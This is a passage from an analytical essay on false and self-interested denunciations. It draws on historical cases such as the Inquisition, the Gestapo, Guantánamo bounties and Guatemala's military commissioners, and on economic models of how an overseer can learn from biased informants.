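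Bergemann infers most motives from the choice of target, but other things could have affected that choice. Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, and hardly any of the Soria records date from the years between then and 1500. Accusations of Jewish practices fell from 46% to 27% of the total, perhaps partly because what there was to report had changed. Bergemann also had to assume, based on evidence from elsewhere, that most of the denouncers were conversos themselves. He acknowledges that prisoners in Muscovy may simply have been more willing to lie than other people.

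The figures of 74% and 28% are the nearest thing in this research to a measured error rate, but they record what officials concluded. Officials sometimes tortured the accused, and those who endured it without confessing helped their own case. Suppose that a share *f* of reports are really false, that officials recognise a share *d* of those, and that they wrongly reject a share *e* of the true ones. Then

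share judged false = *df* + *e*(1 − *f*).

The tsar's officials judged 28% of the reports false, but nobody knows how accurate their judgments were, so the true share could be much higher or lower. If they caught only half of the false reports and never rejected a true one, 56% of the reports were false. If they caught 80% of the false reports but also rejected 20% of the true ones, only about 13% were false.

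A ruler who mainly wants obedience may not care whether denunciations are false. Bergemann argues that even false ones keep people in line, because anyone might be denounced next, and that volunteers let a regime do this with fewer police. The Gestapo had roughly one officer for every 10,000 residents, while the Soviet secret police, which he classes as coercive, had one for every 500. The two forces differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But relying on volunteers reduces the need for officers by letting private citizens decide whom the police pursue, which is also how an overseer becomes captured.

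### More pressure, fewer new names

Bergemann compares settled arrangements, but an authority can also increase the pressure over time. In *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev (2024) followed this day by day in the records of a 1335 trial at Giaveno, in northern Italy. The inquisitor Alberto de Castellario was looking for Waldensians, a religious movement the Church had declared heretical. He questioned 110 people, who made 829 denunciations against 239 individuals in just over five weeks.

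At first the inquisitor learned little. He interviewed priests and other residents, then offered a three-day grace period, and people mostly named others with whom they had no known tie. On February 2 he summoned 12 suspects. Nine appeared the next day and denied everything. On February 4 he had Iohannes Gauterii tortured, and over two days Gauterii gave 65 different names, more than a quarter of all the names the inquisitor heard. After two more men broke under torture, Palmerius Goytrati came back on February 9 "with refreshed memory". From then on everyone who appeared gave names, although the notary recorded only four cases of torture in the whole trial.

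As the pressure grew, people began to denounce those closest to them. By the end, 65% of the denunciations were against fellow members of the congregation and 10% against relatives. This seems to contradict Bergemann, who found that people under pressure named more distant targets, but the two findings may describe different degrees of pressure. Someone facing a vague threat can name a stranger or someone who has died, as people did in Soria and in the first days at Giaveno. Such names would no longer be enough after a second interrogation, when the person might be charged with perjury for earlier denials.

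The inquisitor learned less and less from additional denunciations. The 829 denunciations contained only 239 names, so about seven in ten repeated a name he already had. People preferred to name those who had already been denounced by others, publicly summoned by the inquisitor, or had run away. Villelmus de Oddo, who had fled the village, received 44 denunciations, while Goytrati, a leading member of the congregation, received 24. Naming someone who had fled was fairly safe because he was harder to punish and couldn't name anyone in return. People were also much more likely to name someone who had named them.

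The people who made the 44 denunciations of de Oddo could see who had fled and whom the inquisitor wanted. He may well have been a Waldensian, but the statements would be far better evidence of that if they had come from people who had no way of knowing he was already a suspect. Estévez and colleagues studied who named whom, and their results don't show how many of the 239 were guilty. The results do suggest that an overseer can't judge the quality of its information by the number of reports it receives, especially when it has pressed people to make them.

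### Counting the innocent

Some researchers have studied the people whom an armed group or a court punished. The historian Peter Hart studied the victims of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) between 1916 and 1923. By Kalyvas's account, he compared the IRA's killings with British intelligence and concluded that most of the people the IRA shot, expelled or burned out of their homes had never informed, and that the IRA never suspected the great majority of the real informers. A British intelligence report of 1921 similarly found that all but one of the people the IRA had murdered had given no information.

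This is strong evidence that the IRA's targeting was poor. It is less useful as a measure of false denunciations, because the IRA could have suspected some of its victims without anyone denouncing them. The comparison also relies on British records, which might not include someone who occasionally talked to a local constable. British officials also had reason to deny that a dead man had worked for them, since admitting it could have frightened off other sources.

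Peru's special courts for the Shining Path insurgency convicted many people who later proved to be innocent of helping the rebels. Kalyvas cites a press report that by the summer of 2000 the authorities had released 1,089 of these prisoners through pardons or reversed sentences. The releases show that the courts made serious mistakes on a large scale, but calculating an error rate would require the total number of convictions. Some of the prisoners may also have been convicted because of police mistakes or forced confessions rather than denunciations.

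### The bounties behind Guantánamo

After the United States went to war in Afghanistan in 2001, it distributed leaflets offering rewards for help in catching members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. One offered about $4,285, and another offered "millions of dollars", enough to look after a family, a village and a tribe for life. Bergemann's coercion model covers such rewards. They gave captors a reason to hand over strangers as well as enemies.

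The main evidence on the results is the *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues, 2006), which analysed 517 short summaries of the US government's case for holding people at Guantánamo Bay. Its two lead authors were also lawyers for two of the detainees. The report stated that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force opposed to the Taliban, had captured 86% of the detainees and handed them to the United States while large bounties were on offer.

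The 86% figure is an extrapolation. The summaries identify the captor or the place of capture for only 56% of detainees, and Denbeaux and colleagues assumed that the rest followed the same pattern. The documented share is 47% of all detainees (36% from Pakistan and 11% from the Northern Alliance). The summaries also don't show how many of the captors received a bounty.

The Pentagon asked researchers at the US Military Academy at West Point to respond. In *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, Felter and Brachman (2007) reviewed the same documents, leaving out one duplicate. Of these, 110 named the Pakistani government as the captor, 48 named the Northern Alliance and 25 named US forces. Pakistan and the Northern Alliance were therefore the documented captors in 31% of cases. This share is lower than the one Denbeaux and colleagues reported,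 probably because they also counted people whom others had captured in Pakistan.

They disagreed mainly about how dangerous the detainees were. Denbeaux and colleagues emphasised that 55% of the summaries alleged no hostile act against the United States or its allies. Felter and Brachman replied that 73% contained evidence of a "demonstrated threat". That category included people who had fought or supported hostilities, but also those who had attended a training camp or trained with weapons heavier than a rifle.

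Both teams classified allegations without testing whether they were true. Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not judge this, and the Seton Hall Center for Policy and Research, which Denbeaux's university ran, explained that it had accepted everything the government said about the detainees. The 73% figure therefore does not rule out false accusations made for bounties. A captor who wanted the money had a reason to say that his prisoner was a fighter or had been to a camp, and a summary that repeated his story would count as evidence of a threat.

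The clearest known mistakes involve the Uighurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled persecution in China. Denbeaux and colleagues report that bounty hunters turned them in, and that the US government later conceded that many were not enemy combatants. One of them, Huzaifa Parhat, challenged his detention in a US appeals court, which ruled in his favour in *Parhat v. Gates* (2008) because neither it nor the military tribunal could assess how reliable the US government's evidence was. Parhat argued that several of the key statements came from the Chinese government, which stood to gain if the United States treated Uighurs as terrorists.

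### Why there is no overall error rate

Privately motivated denunciations can be true, so an overseer can't estimate its error rate by counting the ones made from private motives. The woman who betrayed the Norwegian village of Telavåg was angry about her share of the coffee, which places her among Mann's 80 private denouncers, but her information was correct. Kalyvas gives the simpler example of a wife who has long known that her husband is a spy but reports him only when she finds out about his affair.

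Other reports are hard to classify as true or false. In Düsseldorf in 1937, a man accused a former friend of having drawn caricatures of Hitler three years earlier. The artist's aunt had been the accuser's lover. She had left him after he embezzled money, and had then testified against him in court. After twelve days in a Gestapo jail, the artist admitted that the drawings were his but said he had made them before the Nazis came to power. The authorities eventually dropped the case. The accusation was spiteful and correctly identified the artist, but it may have been wrong about the date, which determined whether the drawings were an offence.

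Kalyvas concludes that nobody can estimate the overall proportion of mistakes in civil wars. The figures above can't be averaged to produce an estimate, because Bergemann's figures for Muscovy are shares of reports, while Hart's findings concern people whom the IRA punished. The share of false reports can differ greatly from the share of punished people who are innocent. Suppose an army receives 100 denunciations, of which 30 are false. If it investigates and throws out 20 of the false ones, 10 of the 80 people it punishes will be innocent, or 13%. If it doesn't investigate, and 50 of the guilty hear that soldiers are coming and flee, 30 of the 50 people it catches and punishes will be innocent, or 60%.

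Even a perfect archive would give the rate for only one time and place, because the result depends on the base rate as well as on the informants. The Muscovite figure of 28% is therefore a poor guide to tips about terrorism or welfare fraud. An overseer that wants to know how often its own informants are wrong has to investigate a random sample of their reports. That sample would still miss guilty people whom nobody denounced, such as the informers the IRA never suspected.

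## How did armies, police forces and inquisitions screen denunciations?

Armies and police forces have usually known that many of the denunciations they receive are false. During one operation, a Guatemalan officer told a crowd of villagers to bring him the guerrillas among them, tied up. He warned them not to bring anyone they had a problem with over land, a cow, a woman or money. *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* quotes him in a survey of how armed groups tried to tell true denunciations from false ones. His appeal required no resources, but it gave the villagers no new reason to be honest. Methods more likely to work required resources that armies at war were short of, such as staff, time and willing informants.

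### Local committees and agents

An armed group that can't judge a report itself can let the accused person's neighbours do it. A member of a rebel committee in a Greek village told Kalyvas about a young man who had fallen in love with a woman whose brother stood in the way. The young man kept reporting that the brother spoke against the rebels. The committee member knew about the romance and ignored the reports. An officer from outside the village would have heard only the accusation. The historian Colin Lucas found that revolutionary committees in small French communities also tended to play down denunciations that were obviously made for personal reasons.

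But people who know about everyone's quarrels also have their own. The Greek committee member was vouching for his own fairness, and even in the Vietcong, a highly disciplined movement, local officials sometimes used their authority to settle private feuds. A committee may also attract more denunciations, because it takes much of the blame for any killing and so shields the denouncer.

The Guatemalan army paid and armed former soldiers, known as military commissioners, to represent it in their communities, as Jones explains in *Murder in Guatemala*. In San Pedro La Laguna, a town on Lake Atitlán, these agents staged fake battles and painted guerrilla slogans on walls to trick the army into believing that rebels had infiltrated the town, so that they could run a protection racket. This account comes from a 1988 study by the anthropologists Benjamin Paul and William Demarest, which Kalyvas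 summarises.

*Encuentro de memorias* (Sojuel, Cifuentes-Guerra and Paniagua, 2017) records what residents remembered of those years. One man said the commissioners had accused him and others of leading guerrilla groups, and had forged papers with the groups' stamps on them. Another thought that 200 to 300 people had paid to be left alone. He remembered the price as 5,000 quetzales, a fortune at the time, and some people without cash gave up land instead. Residents said they had never seen any guerrillas in the town.

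An officer checking on San Pedro could have compared the slogans, the papers and the reports of shooting and found that they all agreed, because the same few men had produced them.

### Appeals

A group of San Pedro residents eventually took their complaints above the commissioners, to the army garrison in Santiago Atitlán, where soldiers locked them up for several days. By the residents' account, General Efraín Ríos Montt, who then ruled Guatemala, appeared during their detention and agreed that somebody had to rein in the commissioners. Soldiers went back with the group, arrested the commissioners house by house, and asked the assembled townspeople who should replace them. The four men whom the old commissioners had most recently kidnapped became the new commissioners.

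Many of the complaints that followed failed because the victims had no proof, although some had receipts that the commissioners had carelessly given them for ransom payments. Guatemala's courts were little help. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights reports that witnesses and lawyers refused to take part in open proceedings against the army, and that many judges gave up their independence to avoid being killed. People were even more afraid to bring cases against commissioners and the civil patrols that worked with them.

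The Chinese Communists set up formal appeal procedures, but the police made the arrests, investigated them and largely decided who was guilty. In times of crisis the party suspended appeals. Kalyvas mentions one appeal that succeeded after the revolution. A local official had supported a malicious accusation and forced the accused man to sell his property to pay his accuser, and a review committee reversed the verdict. A committee can order someone to return property, but an appeal can't help a person whom an armed group shot on the day it received his name.

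### Hiding or naming the accuser

If the accused know who has denounced them, they can explain any quarrel behind the accusation, but they can also take revenge. The Spanish Inquisition faced this dilemma from the start. In April 1482 Pope Sixtus IV ordered inquisitors to disclose witnesses' names and full statements, complaining that faithful Christians were being put to death on the word of enemies and rivals. King Ferdinand protested, and the Pope withdrew the order in October. From 1484, rules issued by the first inquisitor general, Tomás de Torquemada, allowed inquisitors to conceal witnesses' names, and concealment soon became normal practice.

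*El miedo al falso testimonio en los procesos inquisitoriales* (Rábade Obradó, 2022) examines the fear of false testimony in the trials at Ciudad Real and Toledo up to 1504. Inquisitors hid witnesses' names to protect them, and the danger was real. In 1500 Juan de Zafra and his son-in-law went looking for a man who had testified against Zafra. When they couldn't find him, they killed the man's pregnant wife and his son. However, the historian Henry Charles Lea thought such attacks were too rare to justify hiding every witness. Secrecy also helped inquisitors cheat. Critics of Diego de Lucero, the inquisitor in Córdoba, accused him of encouraging false testimony, which he could do easily because he never had to name or produce a witness.

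The Inquisition tried to protect both the accused and the witnesses with a procedure called the *tacha*. The accused were not told who had testified, so they listed their enemies, the reason for each quarrel and people who could confirm it. If a listed enemy had testified and the quarrel proved genuine, the inquisitors usually struck out that testimony. Catalina Álvarez, for example, listed the women her husband had been unfaithful with. One of them, a former servant who had become pregnant by him, had testified against her, and the inquisitors acquitted Álvarez.

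The accused had to guess who had testified against them, and the inquisitors could reject even a correct guess. Alfonso Núñez, a tax collector in Ocaña, listed every Jew in the town, saying that they hated him because of disputes over taxes and dice. The inquisitors dismissed this as too general, although five of the six witnesses against him were Jews. Pedro Serrano, a nobleman's steward, correctly named a jealous fellow servant who had predicted that Serrano wouldn't keep his post for three months. The inquisitors decided that the quarrel was not serious enough to disqualify the testimony.

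The *tacha* also tested whether a witness had a grudge, not whether the testimony was true. Someone who secretly kept Jewish practices could use an old quarrel to disqualify a neighbour who had seen them. Rábade Obradó suspects that some of the accused did this.

US commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar had a list of 1,400 people with possible links to insurgents. They planned to ask local sheikhs to confirm or deny each name, but dropped the idea because few would vouch for a suspect, or accuse one, in front of other Iraqis.

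### Outsiders and hooded informers

Another solution is to send in agents who have no enemies in the area. In 1864, during the American Civil War, a Union army inspector in Missouri found that rebels had harmed many of the local soldiers, who were using their position to punish personal enemies. He recommended bringing in troops from other states. The South Vietnamese government posted police chiefs from elsewhere to Phu Yen province, where a US adviser remarked that any vendettas they had would be back home.

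Outsiders have fewer local grudges but know less, so they depend on residents to explain who is who. Captain Prior had no stake in any Baghdad family's quarrel, but a local informant still drew him into one. Kalyvas adds that armed groups use local agents because they lack the staff to watch everyone themselves, so replacing those agents with outsiders would give up the saving in staff.

During the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya in the 1950s, the British used several hooded informers to identify suspects. The British officer Frank Kitson expected two or three of them to recognise any genuine rebel, so a man with a private grudge would need others to pick out the same victim. The method works only if the informers judge separately, but relatives or political allies can agree on a name beforehand. It was also slow, and Kitson described it as laborious and very tiring for the hooded men.

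The British in Kenya were often less careful. The historian David Anderson found that accusations there, including those made by hooded informers, needed no corroboration. In 2003 the Colombian government arrested 74 people in the small town of Cartagena del Chairá on the word of one man, whom many residents accused of malice.

Kalyvas found very few cases of effective cross-checking in civil wars, especially outside areas under one side's full control. An army needs secure roads, records and spare investigators to check a story against a second source. It has these mainly where few people help its enemy. Where one side is dominant but still challenged, its army receives many more useful denunciations but is less able to check them.

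### Penalties for false accusers

An overseer can also try to deter lying by punishing it. The German army in the occupied Soviet Union imprisoned some false accusers and had others whipped in front of their villages. Italian partisans executed people who had joined them to pursue vendettas. In medieval Languedoc, in southern France, inquisitors often imposed penances on people whose main offence was false testimony against the innocent. These penances show that the inquisitors caught some liars, but also that many people thought lying was worth the risk.

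Punishing an informant may come too late to save the person he denounced. On the Philippine island of Leyte during the Japanese occupation, a man who wanted to get rid of a village official got a soldier drunk and told him that the official was receiving letters from town. The soldier shot the official. After sobering up, the soldier found the informant and shot him too.

An overseer can also punish false testimony and still give witnesses a reason to offer it. In the trials that Rábade Obradó studied, a friar complained that a Jewish witness, Ysaque Hadida, had come to a monastery with a companion to testify against a single monk. The inquisitors gave the two men food and money for lost wages, and told them to come back. According to the friar, they then denounced one monk at a time, a month apart, to keep getting meals. The friar was not impartial, since he was defending the accused monks,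 but the authorities did execute Hadida for false testimony against several other people.

The Gestapo concentrated on one motive it had learned to recognise, the desire for a divorce. On February 24, 1941, its headquarters wrote to all local offices about denunciations between relatives, especially husbands and wives. People who denounced their spouses now had to say under oath whether they had started or were considering divorce proceedings. Officers could check with a court whether someone had filed for divorce, but they had no similar record to show whether someone was considering it.

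In 1944 the justice minister, Otto Thierack, tried to reduce the reward for denouncing a spouse. He told judges that a denunciation did not automatically win the denouncer a divorce, even if it exposed a serious crime. For milder offences, he wrote, the community had a greater interest in preserving trust between husband and wife.

*Verhaltensmuster von Frauen im NS Alltag (1933-1945)* (Joshi, 2002) examines fifteen cases in which Düsseldorf wives denounced their husbands. The Gestapo put a lot of effort into such cases. In some 20-page files, 15 or more pages deal with the wife's real motive and the correspondence that followed. Even a wife whose accusation failed could get some of what she wanted, because officers sometimes made a violent or irresponsible husband promise to behave better.

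### Judging the accused instead of the accusation

Many armed groups checked whether the accused fit a profile of the enemy instead of investigating the denunciation. Indian security forces in Punjab looked for young Sikh men with long beards and turbans. The Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, suspected rural teachers and health workers. The Vietcong distrusted people who travelled to market towns, where the government was present. Kalyvas calls this "secondary" profiling, because it begins after someone has supplied a name.

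Screening denunciations by profile is quick and needs no second informant, but most people who fit a profile are innocent. A man with a personal enemy is then in more danger if his job fits the profile. In one Greek village, rebels killed the mayor, probably after a malicious denunciation by the brother of a woman he had falsely promised to marry. His job often required him to deal with the occupation authorities, which may have decided the rebels against him.

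The Gestapo profiled the accused as well as investigating the accuser's motive. Joshi found that a husband whom the regime classed as "Aryan" could hope to escape punishment if his wife was the only witness, and army service or a clean record improved his chances. If he had been a Communist official or sympathiser, her word could be enough to ruin him. For Jewish and Polish husbands, proof of a private motive made no difference. Internal Gestapo directives discriminated between social and political groups, according to *National and Regional Foundations, 1933–1945*, so the unequal treatment did not come only from individual officers' prejudice.

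In September 1942 a Düsseldorf police official caught a Jewish man named Reinhardt hiding his yellow star behind a file. His non-Jewish wife went to the Gestapo, said she was seeking a divorce, and asked it to deport him to Theresienstadt. She told the divorce court that the marriage had broken down long before. But prison censors intercepted an affectionate letter she had written to her husband, and the Gestapo jailed her for 21 days for giving false information about her private life. It sent Reinhardt to a concentration camp anyway, and he died there in January 1943. The Gestapo's checks could stop a wife from using it for her own ends, but they did not protect Reinhardt, because it already wanted to destroy him.

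### Why they kept using bad sources

Overseers often had no better source than denunciations. One US officer in Iraq admitted that hooded informants made plenty of mistakes, but said they knew the area better than his soldiers did. Another, faced with contradictory stories from informers and their victims, protested, "I am not freaking Sherlock Holmes." The Gestapo also depended on voluntary denunciations. In figures by the historian Robert Gellately, reproduced by the University of Oregon, these were the largest source of information on forbidden contacts between Germans and Polish workers in most of the three regions sampled. The Gestapo discovered none of these cases by direct observation.

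The people who decided whom to punish also feared missing a guilty person more than killing an innocent one. An Italian partisan argued that his group had to kill suspected spies on minimal evidence, because proof might come only with the death or arrest of a comrade. Suppose an army has the list from the imaginary village, with 6 guilty names and 39 innocent ones. It will prefer shooting everyone on the list to shooting no one if it thinks sparing one rebel helper is more than six and a half times as bad as killing one innocent villager. Commanders who care little about the villagers will easily make that judgment.

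The overseer made these choices. Dörner (2001), in *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*, argues that only the Nazi regime's behaviour turned denunciations from irrelevant remarks into politically significant acts. A spiteful neighbour was dangerous because the police were willing to act on what she told them.

### Can killing the wrong people still deter the right ones?

Armed groups have another reason to tolerate bad information if, as Kalyvas argues, killings deter people as long as the group seems to choose its victims. In support, he cites the IRA's campaign against informers. The British intelligence report of 1921 described nearly all of the victims as innocent of informing but recognised that the campaign was highly effective. He also cites the Phoenix programme, a US-backed campaign against the Vietcong's civilian organisation, which writers have called both inaccurate and very effective.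 In Greece, too, he says, many killings deterred people although the victims were innocent.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta pointed out to Kalyvas that, on this logic, the best strategy would be to pick victims at random and make the choice look deliberate. Kalyvas replies that this would be hard because people would notice obvious mistakes, and a network of local agents large enough to look convincing would produce some accurate information anyway.

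An armed group can deter people while killing mostly innocent victims, even if nobody is deceived. If the army shoots everyone on the list from the imaginary village, it kills 6 of the 20 rebel helpers (30%) but only 39 of the other 980 villagers (4%). A helper who expects the army to keep choosing victims this way can cut his risk from 30% to 4% by stopping. If the army instead shot 45 people at random, everyone would face the same 4.5% risk, and only a mistaken belief about the victims could persuade anyone that it was safer not to help the rebels.

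To tell which of these a real campaign resembled, a historian would need to know how many of the enemy's helpers went unpunished. Hart found that the IRA in Ireland never suspected the great majority of real informers, which suggests that informers ran a fairly low risk. If the killings did deter people there, it was probably largely because people overestimated that risk.

It is harder to show that the killings deterred anyone. British officers could notice that people had stopped talking to them, but people might have stopped because they had come to support the IRA or because the police had left the area. A good test would compare similar places with and without killings, before and after the killings began, while each side's control stayed the same. Kalyvas's examples are mostly the judgments of observers and participants. A Vietnamese villager he quotes said that nobody could work out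 whether four people executed by the Vietcong had been government agents, and that everybody was afraid. Fear and uncertainty may have been enough to keep that village quiet, even if nobody believed the victims were guilty.

Many people in San Pedro La Laguna did not believe the victims were guilty. Residents told Sojuel and colleagues that envy, land and money were behind the disappearances. One said that anybody who wanted a man dead only had to complain about him, and he would be taken from his house that night. People still paid and kept quiet until they turned on the commissioners in 1982. But their silence doesn't show that the killings stopped anyone from helping the guerrillas, since the residents knew of no guerrillas to help.

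Whether the commissioners captured the army depends on what the army wanted. If it wanted to find guerrillas, they misled it. But ODHAG (2022), the human rights office of Guatemala's Catholic archdiocese, concluded that the army's strategy made civilians the central target. If the army mainly wanted an obedient population, the commissioners' racket served both the army's purposes and their own, at least for a while.

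Killing innocent people can also drive others to the enemy. A Guatemalan woman said she had joined the guerrillas to avoid being killed by *envidia*, or envy, meaning that a personal enemy might denounce her to the army. An Afghan villager warned US troops that the Russians had relied on informers, arrested the wrong people and turned everyone against them.

An enemy can also exploit careless screening. In the late 1950s the French encouraged suspicion among Algerians, and a local FLN commander responded with a campaign of terror. He is said to have had as many as 3,000 people executed, most of them innocent.

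## What can an overseer learn from people who want a particular decision?

Kitson used hooded informers, and the Inquisition used lists of enemies, to try to learn from people with an interest in the answer. Economists have built mathematical models of this problem since around 1980. In the simplest models, an informant knows something the overseer needs to know, but wants a different decision from the one the overseer would make with the same knowledge. How much the overseer can learn depends on whether the informant can lie freely, and on whether someone who wants the opposite decision can also speak. The models mostly assume that everyone reasons well and that the overseer knows what the informant wants, so they usually overstate how much a real overseer can learn.

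### Claims that nobody can check

The standard model of claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk, comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a mayor knows how strong the rebels around his town are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The army doesn't know, and thinks every value equally likely. It wants a garrison whose size, also between 0 and 1, matches the rebels' strength. The mayor wants one that is 0.1 larger. If the true strength is *θ* and the army sends a garrison of size *a*, then

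army's loss = (*θ* − *a*)² and mayor's loss = (*θ* + *b* − *a*)²,

where *b* is the mayor's bias, here 0.1.

The mayor can't credibly report the exact strength. If the army believed him, he would add 0.1 to the true figure. If it subtracted 0.1 from whatever he said, he would add 0.2, and so on. But the army can believe a vaguer report, such as whether the strength is below or above 0.3. If he says "below", the army's best choice is a garrison of 0.15, the middle of that range. If he says "above", it is 0.65. The mayor can't get anything in between, so a lie would often bring him far more soldiers than he wants. When the true strength is 0.2, he wants a garrison of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". When it is 0.35, he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above".

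The dividing line has to sit where the mayor doesn't care which garrison he gets. At a cutoff *t*, the garrison he wants, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the two on offer, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. That gives

*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*,

which is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. With a bias of 0.2, the cutoff falls to 0.1. At 0.25 it reaches zero, which means that the mayor would call the rebels strong whatever he knew. The army then learns nothing from him and sends a garrison of 0.5.

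An informant with a smaller bias can credibly report more detail. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that in this example each range must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With a bias of 0.05, the mayor can credibly distinguish three ranges, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would not fit on the scale. Crawford and Sobel proved that informants in a much wider class of cases can likewise report only which of a limited number of ranges the truth is in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

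The ranges get longer in the direction of the mayor's bias. He wants more soldiers, so he would rather not say that the rebels are weak. When he does say so, he narrows the truth down to a range of 0.3, but when he says they are strong, he leaves a range of 0.7.

The mayor's temptation to exaggerate also hurts him. Without any report, the army's average squared error is 0.083, and his two-way report cuts it to 0.031. His own average loss is then 0.041. If he could commit to reporting the exact truth, his loss would be only 0.01, because he would always get a garrison slightly smaller than he wanted. Even the two-way report isn't guaranteed, because if the army ignores the mayor, he has no reason to speak accurately, and the army is then right to ignore him.

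An army can learn less from a villager who wants his neighbour arrested, guilty or not, than from the mayor. The villager would make the same accusation either way, so if the army knows this, it learns nothing from the accusation.

The bounty hunter might still be believed about something else. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't care which good it is. The customer would learn nothing if he praised both, but he can credibly say which is better, and that raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In the same way, a bounty hunter who gets the same reward for either of two suspects could credibly tell the army which is more likely to be a rebel. But he is honest only because he has no reason to lie. Wolitzky points out that a slight private preference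 between the two goods would probably determine what the seller recommends. Similarly, a bounty hunter who mildly disliked one suspect would name that one.

### Facts that can be hidden but not faked

A salesman who may keep quiet about a product's faults but can't lie about them has much less power over his customer. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a buyer who assumes the worst about anything such a salesman leaves out will learn everything that matters. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman's 1980 paper on warranties with essentially the same argument.

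Suppose used cars are graded from 1 to 5, with each grade equally common. Every salesman has a certificate of his car's grade, which he can show or withhold. If buyers assume that a car without a certificate is average, they will value it at 3, so salesmen with cars of grade 4 or 5 will show their certificates. Buyers will then realise that the remaining cars are grades 1 to 3, and value them at 2. That gives salesmen with grade 3 cars a reason to show their certificates too. Buyers will then value the remaining cars at 1.5, so salesmen with grade 2 cars will do the same. Only grade 1 cars are left, so buyers can infer that a car without a certificate is grade 1.

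Milgrom's own proof is shorter. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he will stay vague only if that leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full facts would. This means the buyer never underrates a product. But a buyer who draws correct conclusions is right on average, so he could overrate some products only if he underrated others. He therefore judges every product correctly.

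Easterbrook (1996), in *Adversary Inferences*, illustrates this scepticism with a salesman who says that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A trusting customer may imagine 40, but a sceptical one concludes that it gets exactly 35, since the salesman could just as easily have said 36 if that were true. The sceptical customer also concludes that the bumpers are the weakest the law allows, because the salesman hasn't mentioned them.

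Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, lists what the customer needs for this to work:

- a way to check the salesman's claims after the sale, and penalties if they prove false
- knowledge of what the salesman wants
- knowledge of which facts matter, such as that some cars have weaker bumpers than others
- knowledge of what the salesman knows
- the ability to make a good decision once the facts are out.

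Assuming the worst is correct only if the buyer knows what the salesman knows, a condition that is easy to overlook. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Suppose instead that half of the used cars have never had an inspection, and that buyers can't tell which. A salesman with a grade 1 or 2 car can hide his certificate and pass for someone who never had one. Buyers will value a car without a certificate at about 2.6, the average for all such cars. They will pay too much for the bad cars and too little for the uninspected ones, which are worth 3 on average. Assuming the worst would no longer be correct, because many silent salesmen have no certificate to hide.

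In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman knows many facts, but the buyer has time to hear only a few. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one he heard. Someone with ten observations about a neighbour and time to report three will likewise choose the three most incriminating. The listener should assume that the other seven are no more incriminating than the mildest of the three.

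### When lies have a price

Unlike the salesman, most informants can lie, but big lies are riskier for them than small ones. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) study informants who lose more from a false report the further it is from the truth.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how an overseer can use the risk an informant takes by exaggerating. Suppose the strength of the case against a suspect is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the police should arrest him only if it is above zero. The informant always wants the arrest and is willing to overstate the case by up to 0.4. Overstating it by more would put him at greater risk than the arrest is worth to him.

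If the police act on any report of 0.2 or more, every informant with a case stronger than −0.2 will claim at least 0.2. The police will then wrongly make an arrest whenever the case is between −0.2 and 0. If they require at least 0.4, only informants with a case above zero can exaggerate enough to reach it, so the police make no mistakes.

This strictness forces even people with sound accusations to exaggerate, because the police won't act on a truthful report of 0.3. The police must also know how much informants are willing to exaggerate. If informants would overstate a case by 0.6, the police would again arrest everyone with a case of −0.2 or stronger, while believing that they had screened out every weak case.

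### Informants who want opposite things

An overseer who can't reason like Milgrom's buyer may be able to rely on a second informant instead. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), from which Easterbrook drew his conditions, examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated and well-informed overseer may not need competition, since scepticism can get the facts out of one informant. Competition is not generally enough for an overseer who lacks those qualities, but it can make up for a lack of knowledge or scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

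Suppose a judge believes whatever evidence she sees and never wonders what is missing. Two neighbours dispute a debt, and both hold copies of all the receipts. If the judge is about to order too large a payment, the debtor will show her another receipt, and if the payment is too small, the creditor will. Even this judge can stop only at the correct sum, because for every mistake she might make, someone prefers the correct decision and can prove it is correct.

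Easterbrook doubts that real trials meet these requirements. Neither lawyer knows everything the other side knows, so they can't always point out what the other has left out. Nobody can inspect what a witness saw the way a buyer can inspect a bumper, and American courts seldom punish perjury. The law also forbids some reasonable inferences. For example, a prosecutor may not suggest to jurors that a defendant's failure to testify counts against him. The scholars Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi were more hopeful about juries, but Easterbrook thinks they assumed conditions that courts don't meet. He would prefer jurors with more expertise who hear many cases.

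Other models support the view that competition works best when lying is hard. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, consider rivals who choose what tests to run and can't hide or alter the results. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the overseer learns the whole truth in most cases. If there are only two possibilities, such as guilty and innocent, this happens as long as one of the rivals has a real stake in what the overseer believes. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, lets two opposed informants lie at some loss to themselves. The overseer can still learn everything in that model, but Vaccari considers such outcomes implausible.

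A second informant who can lie may mislead the overseer in the other direction. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding an opposed informant helps the overseer if the newcomer loses enough by lying. As that loss grows, the newcomer stops distorting his reports but still restrains the original informant. A very sceptical overseer may be better off with a single informant. When the police in the arrest example insisted on 0.4, they made no mistakes with one informant, so adding a second could only have caused some.

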